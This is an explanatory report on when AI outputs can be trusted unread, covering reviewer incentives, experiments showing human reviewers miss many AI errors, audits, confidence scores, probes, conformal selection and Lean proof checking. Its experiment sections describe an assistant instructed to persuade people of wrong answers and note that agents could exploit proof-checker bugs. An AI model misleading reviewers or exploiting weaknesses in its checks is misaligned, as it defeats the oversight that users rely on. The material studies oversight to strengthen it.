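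Yin and colleagues prove that when payments depend only on whether outputs are right, the pay needed for careful review grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Cleverer schemes of this kind may slow that growth but can't stop it. Their model doesn't allow negative pay, so the employer can't fine a reviewer for missing an error. A doctor who could lose a licence has a stronger reason to check carefully than a reviewer in this model.

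*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people with no suitable incentive to check tend to accept the AI's recommendation, even when their own judgement would have given a better result. When bonuses were aimed at the cases where human judgement adds most, results improved but people completed fewer tasks.

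Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and rewarding reviewers for catching them. Suppose the employer plants an error in 2% of outputs, and careful reading catches 40% of these. A bonus of $1,250 per catch gives the reviewer an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × $1,250 = $10 per output for reading carefully, however rare real errors are. The employer pays the bonus on only 0.8% of outputs, so its average cost is also $10 per output. An employer able to verify every correction could instead reward the discovery of real errors, but at an error rate of 0.1%, the same average reward would require a $25,000 prize about once in 2,500 outputs. Planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to catch only the planted ones.

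Review also costs less if a model's errors are predictable. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and all its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of its tasks. Within that tenth the error rate is 10%, so the bonus drops from $2,500 to $250, and the employer need only offer it on a tenth of the outputs. Wharton draws the same lesson from Bastani and Cachon's work: a firm may be better off with an AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others than with one that fails rarely and at random.

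## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In the examples of the review rule, reviewers caught 40% of errors. The case for using outputs without review depends heavily on this rate, because an employer who stops reviewing lets through only the additional errors that its reviewers would have caught. In recent experiments, the rate varied greatly between tasks and sometimes fell when reviewers had help from a model.

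### The same accuracy with fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 items came from eight sets of questions that resemble AI oversight, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. About three people answered each item in each condition, and the researchers counted their most common answer as the committee's verdict.

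Some committees worked unaided, while others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from simply adopting its top answer.

Committees were right on 62.5% of all items without Sonnet's suggestions and 61.7% with them. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without the suggestions to 20.6% with them.

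The average hides this because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, it would get 653 right and 347 wrong, and the committees would give these numbers of right answers:

| Committee | Where Sonnet is right (653) | Where Sonnet is wrong (347) | All items (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With the help, reviewers gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so the total fell by only 8. But someone who would otherwise use Sonnet's output unread gains nothing from the 48, because those outputs were already right. She benefits only when reviewers correct Sonnet's errors, and the help reduced those corrections by almost half.

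A different kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People then edited those answers and filled in the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Unaided committees were right about unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, so committees with AI help missed more unsafe plans.

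These figures are imperfect estimates of a detection rate. Shi and colleagues kept only question sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute. Nobody would use a model without review if it were wrong a third of the time, and a more reliable model's errors may be easier or harder to spot. The researchers also ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. The unaided committees answered the questions themselves instead of reviewing an answer, so their 36.7% measures how often an independent opinion could have corrected the model.

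Always replacing Sonnet's answer with the unaided committee's would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. Shi and colleagues looked for a rule for choosing between the two sources in 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and people's answers. The best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better source.

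### Where a check goes wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched people review an agent's work step by step. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

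Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The other 43 survived for different reasons:

| What happened | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
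| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

So most of the failures were not due to people skipping the review. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero, but participants needed some idea of what might be wrong to think of that test.

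Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so an employer can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the difference is presumably time spent making the repair.

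Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is a poor prediction for any particular task.

These participants had a brief that listed every requirement. A reviewer has a harder job when they must notice that the agent misunderstood the user, or that the user forgot to mention last year's accounts.

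### Checking that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People who work with machines often assume the machine is right and give too little attention to signs that it isn't. Psychologists call this automation bias and were studying it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. It can combine with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, much longer than most reviewers get.

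The reviewers' final answers were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's were right 75% of the time, so the reviewers would have done about as well by accepting every answer without checking. A group that also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 scored 73%. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, though that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

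When GPT-4 was wrong, the research made people *more* confident in its answer on average. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That is a reason for slightly more confidence, but only slightly. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and her research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds no contradiction, the probability that the answer is right becomes

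*0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%*

Her confidence in wrong answers would end up at 79% in four cases out of five and at zero in the fifth, for an average of about 63%. A reviewer who weighs the evidence correctly should therefore become less confident in wrong answers on average, even when her research rarely exposes them. The freelancers' confidence went up instead, even in a second wave of the experiment that paid $15 for each correct answer.

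Lack of expertise can't explain every failure of this kind. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list told them which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers' lists showed four correct answers, for a fair mark of 8, while others showed only one, for a fair mark of 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grader.

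When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. In the study's regression, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

The harsh mark was wrong by three points, and the teachers had everything they needed to work out the right one, yet they left about half of the error uncorrected whether the mark was attributed to an AI grader or a colleague. That remaining error is more striking than the difference between the two labels. The teachers were judging an invented case for a small charity donation and might take more care with their own students. They rated the AI grader as less able and less fair than a colleague but let more of its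 harsh error stand, so asking reviewers whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

### What reviewers learn from a good record

Reviewers who defer too much at first might learn from experience to defer less. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the third of four experiments, some of them then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

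Half the groups learned the correct answer after each conversation and half did not. These shares of students gave up their correct answer on the fifth question:

| Feedback | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how many students followed it, since chance could easily explain the gap between 38% and 48%. Students didn't notice that it had misled them four times in a row. When they got feedback, they noticed and far fewer followed it.

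But the feedback also made students much more likely to accept a good assistant's first error. Of those who had seen it succeed four times, two thirds gave up an answer they had been almost certain of when the assistant disagreed. A reviewer who has learned that a model is very reliable is in the same position when it makes a rare error. She may catch a smaller share of errors because the model's record is good, so it is risky to apply a detection rate measured on an older, worse model to a newer one.

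The assistant in this experiment had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to resist. Among students who saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer, 17% adopted the wrong answer on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the assistant. A reviewer might therefore catch more errors by reading only the output than by also reading the model's arguments for it.

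### Ways to improve review

In defense of human review, these experiments mostly tested people with little training and poor tools. Feedback helped in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where it cut the success of a consistently wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The programmers made extra checks just as often, in about nine tasks out of ten, but more of the checks could expose the defect. Practice may account for some of this improvement, because every participant got the same feedback.

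The effect of a visible failure may not last long. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what happened to the students whose assistant had a good record.

Both results strengthen the case for planting errors in the work reviewers check, which the previous section recommended as a way to reward careful reading. Planted errors would also give reviewers regular feedback and keep them from seeing an unbroken run of correct outputs. None of these experiments tested whether planted errors have these effects. If vigilance fades after one good output, an employer would have to plant errors often.

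Warning people that an AI makes mistakes helps a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had students sort images of invented tissue samples with advice from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. But in a later experiment, people who had received a warning still made more errors than people who sorted the images without AI.

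It may work better to change what reviewers see. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and an older model, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Jain and others, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict. Reviewers could also commit to an answer before they see the model's, but that would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

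### When approval only moves responsibility

Experiments have long shown that adding a person to an AI system doesn't automatically improve its decisions. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. They did worse at making decisions but better at creating content, and the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The systems tested are now old, but one pattern is still useful. The combination usually beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

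This suggests that review adds most when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists did better on average when they received extra information about the case, but not when they received an AI's predictions. Unlike the freelancers, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as if they were independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

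A user reviewing work done for her has that kind of advantage over the model, because she knows what she meant. So does a programmer who can devise the refund test. An employee who reads a fluent report on an unfamiliar subject, can't test it, and hasn't heard about past mistakes has to rely mostly on what the model wrote. She may still catch some obvious mistakes, but by approving the report she becomes responsible for the ones she misses. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that people can keep formal responsibility for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility.

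Weak review can leave an organisation less safe than no review if managers relax other precautions because a person signs off. Suppose reviewers catch 39% of an agent's errors, so 61% get through, and the firm then gives the agent more freedom. If the average loss from each remaining error grows by more than 64% (1 / 0.61 ≈ 1.64), total losses will be higher than if the firm had kept the old limits and reviewed nothing. Removing the backup server's thirty-day store because someone checks the deletions could easily increase the average loss by that much.

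## What evidence can show that outputs are reliable enough to use unread?

Someone who stops reviewing a model's outputs needs another reason to believe that they are good enough. Under the review rule, they are good enough when a review would cost more than it saves on average. If a review costs $10 and catches 40% of errors, and an error costs $2,500, the user needs evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

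### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way is to check a random sample of outputs thoroughly and count the errors. Suppose an auditor checks *n* outputs and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean sample would be

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 outputs. A model with an error rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean outputs less than 5% of the time, so a clean sample supports an error rate under 1% at 95% confidence.

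Even a few errors weaken the claim that the error rate is low. One error in 300 outputs supports only a claim that the rate is under 1.6%, and three errors raise that limit to 2.6%. The backup agent's four failures in 20,000 requests support a rate under 0.046%, but for companies that had recently changed their backup system, three failures in 200 are consistent with a rate as high as 3.8%. Showing that a rate is under 0.1% requires checking 3,000 outputs and finding no errors, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each.

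These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only a share *d* of them can conclude no more than

*p < 3 / (n × d)*

If reviewers catch 40% of errors, finding none in 300 outputs supports only the claim that the error rate is under 2.5%. An audit therefore has to be slower and better equipped than routine review. This is feasible because an audit covers a few hundred outputs instead of all of them.

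The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until they find no errors in 300 consecutive outputs will eventually succeed, even with a fairly bad model. The outputs also have to be separate cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases, and they treat cases from the same patient or customer as a group. A hundred outputs for each of three customers are weaker evidence about the next customer than one output for each of 300.

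### Using only the confident answers

An audit estimates the average error rate but doesn't show which outputs are wrong. The model's confidence may help identify them. For example, if 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, sorting them by confidence might put 12 errors in the 600 most confident answers and 88 in the other 400. The user could then use the 600 unread, with an error rate of 2%, and review the rest, where the rate is 22%.

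If a review costs $10 and catches 40% of errors, reviewing the less confident group saves money when an error costs more than about $114. For the confident group, an error would have to cost more than $1,250. Review would still leave about 53 errors in the 400 less confident answers, more than four times as many as in the 600 confident answers that nobody read.

Calibration isn't enough for choosing which answers to read. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives a reader no way to tell which answers are safest to leave unread.

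This requires models to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The split in the example gives about 0.77. Chatrath and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 16 AI agents on a medical task and found AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.71. Claude Opus 5 was right in 75.7% of cases overall and in 83.1% of the half it was most confident about. That difference is useful but much smaller than the one in the example.

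The method used to extract a model's confidence also matters. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities of the answer's tokens, once calibrated, tracked correctness.

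Faulty software can make a confidence score worthless. One common method is to ask a model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty, read that probability at a point where the models were about to write something else, often an answer letter. For three Qwen models, the resulting score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on exam questions and worse than chance on trivia. Nobody could tell this from the scores alone, so a user needs a sample of answers already marked right or wrong to check whether a confidence score works on her task.

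### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

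The company calls this number the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misread. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. The formula is

*guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined)*

so it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Suppose one model answers 75% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the others. It is wrong on about 15% of all questions. A model that answers 55% correctly and guesses on 4% of the others is wrong on about 2%. Leaving partial answers aside, about 16% of the answers that the first model gives are wrong, compared with 3% for the second. Someone who wants to use answers unread may well prefer the second, although it knows less.

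A low guessing rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Astra, by contrast, gets more questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, whose best score is 79%. The current version of the test also leaves out questions that had become too easy, so even the share of wrong answers on it would overstate the error rate in most ordinary work.

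Figures reported by developers need the same care. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. A user who can't see the test questions and how the answers were scored can't tell which figure, if either, applies to her work.

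### Do hidden states add anything?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers might detect errors that a model's confidence doesn't reveal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tests this on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model had to decide whether statements in logic puzzles were true, false or unknown. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated any answer, to predict whether it would be right. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, which is barely better than guessing.

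An earlier version of the test used everything before the line marked "final answer". Kirin then found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The 48-token test removes this problem, but the probe may still only be detecting that a puzzle is hard. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

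Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question to hold difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detects more than difficulty. But on a second set of questions, a language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text did about as well as the probe. And once the probed model had finished several answers to a question, using the probe in addition to the answers' agreement with one another did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to hold back.

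In other studies, hidden states usually add little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to information from the output raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether certain identifiers existed, the AUROC rose by at most 0.004, but the output alone already gave a nearly perfect prediction. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. Carmichael adds that the output can't supply the rest, so in some models probes may catch errors made with full confidence.

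*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found accuracy gains of at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise, and offers a good explanation. A model's hidden states must encode whether it will refuse a question, because the model itself determines that, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world. If a model has learned a false date as firmly as a true one, its hidden states may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

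*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for using hidden states. With only fifty labelled science questions, it found a direction in a small model's hidden states that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities. But on a sentence-completion test, directions learned from science questions did 11 to 27 percentage points worse than token probabilities, and using such a direction to choose among a model's own free-form trivia answers lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes for truthfulness generalise only between tasks that need the same skill.

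A user would therefore need labelled examples from her own kind of task to train a probe, and more to test it. She can use such examples to audit outputs or set a confidence cut-off without access to hidden states. Probes may still be worth adding if she has that access and confident errors could have serious consequences, but they can't replace the audit.

### A guarantee for a selected batch

A user who picks a cut-off because it looked good on past answers may have been lucky. Conformal selection corrects for this. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) apply it to language models in *Conformal Alignment*, with tests on question answering and radiology reports. In outline, it works like this:

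1. Someone marks *n* past outputs as good or bad. These are the calibration cases.
2. A scoring method, which may be a predictor trained on separate labelled cases, gives a score to each calibration case and to each of *m* new outputs.
3. For each new output *j*, the user counts the bad calibration cases that score at least as high. If there are *Bⱼ* of them, she computes *pⱼ = (1 + Bⱼ) / (n + 1)*.
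4. She ranks the new outputs by score and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th output satisfies *pⱼ ≤ α × k / m*. She uses the top *k* unread.

Here *α* is the share of bad outputs that the user will tolerate among those she uses. Multiplying *pⱼ* by *m* estimates the number of bad outputs among the new ones that score at least as high as output *j*. Dividing that number by *k* gives the estimated share of bad outputs in the top *k*, and the user takes as many outputs as she can while this estimate stays within *α*.

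Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and 1,000 new answers, and she will tolerate 2%. To use 600 answers unread, she needs *pⱼ* for the 600th answer to be at most 0.02 × 600 / 1,000 = 0.012. That allows 11 bad calibration cases with scores at least as high as that answer's, since (1 + 11) / 1,000 = 0.012. If there are 12, she has to use fewer than 600 answers or find a larger number that passes the same test.

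The method guarantees that the expected share of bad outputs among those selected is at most *α*. "Expected" means an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so one batch of 600 might contain 20 bad answers and another five. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single answer.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, which is the method's main attraction. If scores were unrelated to quality and 10% of outputs were bad, the estimated share of bad answers would stay near 10% however few the user took, so the method would usually select none. Better scores let the user use more answers unread under the same guarantee.

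The mathematics requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the combined cases would be equally likely to appear in any order. Labelled questions from one hospital can't be assumed exchangeable with questions from another hospital with different patients.

### Combining the evidence

READY, the procedure in *READY or Not*, combines a confidence cut-off with an audit. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tried it on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. Verdicts with confidence above the cut-off would be used unread, and a clinician would review the others.

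The researchers used half the cases to choose each agent's cut-off and the other half to test it. The agent and clinician together had to be right at least 76% of the time, and the lower end of a 95% confidence bound had to clear that target. When choosing the cut-off, the researchers aimed five percentage points higher as a safety margin. Across a range of targets, 95% of the arrangements they tried passed the test with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

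| Agent | Right without review (first half) | Sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Passes at 76% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence separates right from wrong verdicts less well. GLM-5.2 is more accurate than either but still fails because its estimate exceeds the target by too little to rule out chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values across all the cases, so the researchers couldn't find a workable cut-off.

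These reliability figures include the clinician's work, which nobody measured. Chatrath and colleagues assume that 90% of reviewed cases end up right. If *c* is the share used unread, *a* the accuracy of that share and *h* the success rate after review, then

*R = c × a + (1 − c) × h*

For Sonnet 5, 0.856 = 0.704 × *a* + 0.296 × 0.9, so *a*, the accuracy of the verdicts that would go out unread, is about 84%. Roughly one in six of those verdicts was wrong. An arrangement can pass even if only 76% of its unread verdicts are correct, though hardly anyone would want to use such verdicts in a hospital. A user who wants to rely on unread verdicts has to set a separate accuracy target for them.

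The assumption about clinicians also looks optimistic given the experiments on human review. Sonnet 5's arrangement would pass if at least 67.7% of reviewed cases ended up right. If its accuracy was about the same in both halves, the agent got about 46% of the reviewed cases right before review. If reviewers then caught 39% of the errors, as the programmers did with hidden defects, and introduced no new ones, the total would rise to about 67%, just short of the threshold. Clinicians may do much better than the programmers, most of whom were not experts, but a hospital would have to measure that.

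### When the evidence stops applying

All of this evidence comes from past cases, and the work can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 5% of its tasks are hard, its overall error rate is just under 1%. If people then trust it with more difficult work because of its good record, and 30% of its tasks are hard, the rate rises to 3.35%. This is the reference-class problem again, and it undermines a guarantee from conformal selection as well as a simple audit. Repeating a small audit regularly, and auditing hard tasks separately, would at least reveal the change.

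A new version of a model can also do worse on a particular job while improving overall. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis's general index but fell 14 points below GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of answering questions about code, because it more often left out key facts. Chatrath and colleagues require a fresh audit whenever the model, its tools or the kind of case changes materially. If an audit takes 50 hours and the model changes every month, using its outputs unread requires 50 hours of auditing a month.

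Samples of this size will usually miss rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 causes a loss of $5 million, the expected loss is $500 per output, yet an audit of 300 has only a 3% chance of including such a case. Conformal selection counts that output as one bad answer, the same as a misspelled name. READY lets an organisation add a limit on severe failures, but supporting a rate under 0.01% would take about 30,000 outputs without a severe failure. Restricting what an agent can destroy is usually more practical than trying to prove that it will never destroy anything important.

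A wrong standard of correctness is the hardest fault to notice. Suppose a model misreads 3% of requests in ways that still fit the wording. A sample of 300 outputs contains about nine misreadings. An auditor who has only the written requests marks all nine as correct and reports an error rate under 1%, when the true rate is at least 3%. The same mistake affects confidence scores tested against the auditor's labels, probes trained on them, and conformal guarantees computed from them. A larger sample makes the reported error rate more precise but doesn't correct it.

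Asking users what they meant would correct much of this, but it wouldn't reveal requirements they never noticed. To measure success at the underlying goal, an auditor has to return to a sample of outputs weeks or months later and find out what happened.

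## Can tests, proofs or a second model replace human review?

An audit estimates how many outputs are wrong, but errors outside the audited sample still reach the user. An automatic check can examine every output and uses few resources per run. Under the review rule, such a check is worth running even when errors are rare or minor, provided it catches enough of them. For mathematical proofs, it catches close to 100% of errors.

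### Proofs that nobody has to read

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Checking a proof takes only computer time, even if finding it took years.

Users don't have to trust the author of a proof, because the kernel applies the same rules to every step. Guessing or trying to cheat doesn't help a model unless it also finds a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in such bugs found in 2026, partly with the help of AI. He had not seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked. The usual protection is to run a proof through several separately written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker that comes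 with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading one line per second without a break would take 197 days. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes.

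A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each used a model to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. ETH states that some constant *c* > 0 exists such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least

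*2^(c × n)*

Refuting the exponential time hypothesis requires an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *c × n* for every positive *c*, where *n* is the number of variables. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of such an algorithm without human input.

Two days after the announcements, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". He was justified in relying on the result without checking it, because OpenAI had released a Lean proof, Anthropic had published its own paper, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs.

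### The statement still needs a reader

Lean establishes that the statement in the file is true, but someone still has to confirm that it is the statement people care about. OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof give slightly different running times. The exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) in the paper and to *n* (log log *n*)² / √(log *n*) in the Lean proof, which is a weaker result. But dividing the Lean exponent by *n* leaves

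*(log log n)² / √(log n)*

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows and so eventually falls below any *c*. The Lean theorem therefore still refutes ETH. The kernel can't make that comparison, because the paper isn't part of what it checks. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Anthropic's documentation is open about this limit. As Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, it warns that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says" and explains that Anthropic kept the file short so that people could check.

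A true, correctly stated theorem may still not help the person who wanted it. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem answers a theorist's question about whether ETH holds, but it doesn't help an engineer who hoped to solve scheduling problems faster.

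Small changes to a formal statement can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) attains its maximum. One is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. The third swaps "there is a point *x*" and "for every point *y*", so it means only that for every *y* there is an *x* where the function is at least as high as at *y*, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y*. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

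The false version is less dangerous because nobody will be able to prove it, whereas a statement that is too easy can have a valid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example of a false version, a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows the numbers to be zero.

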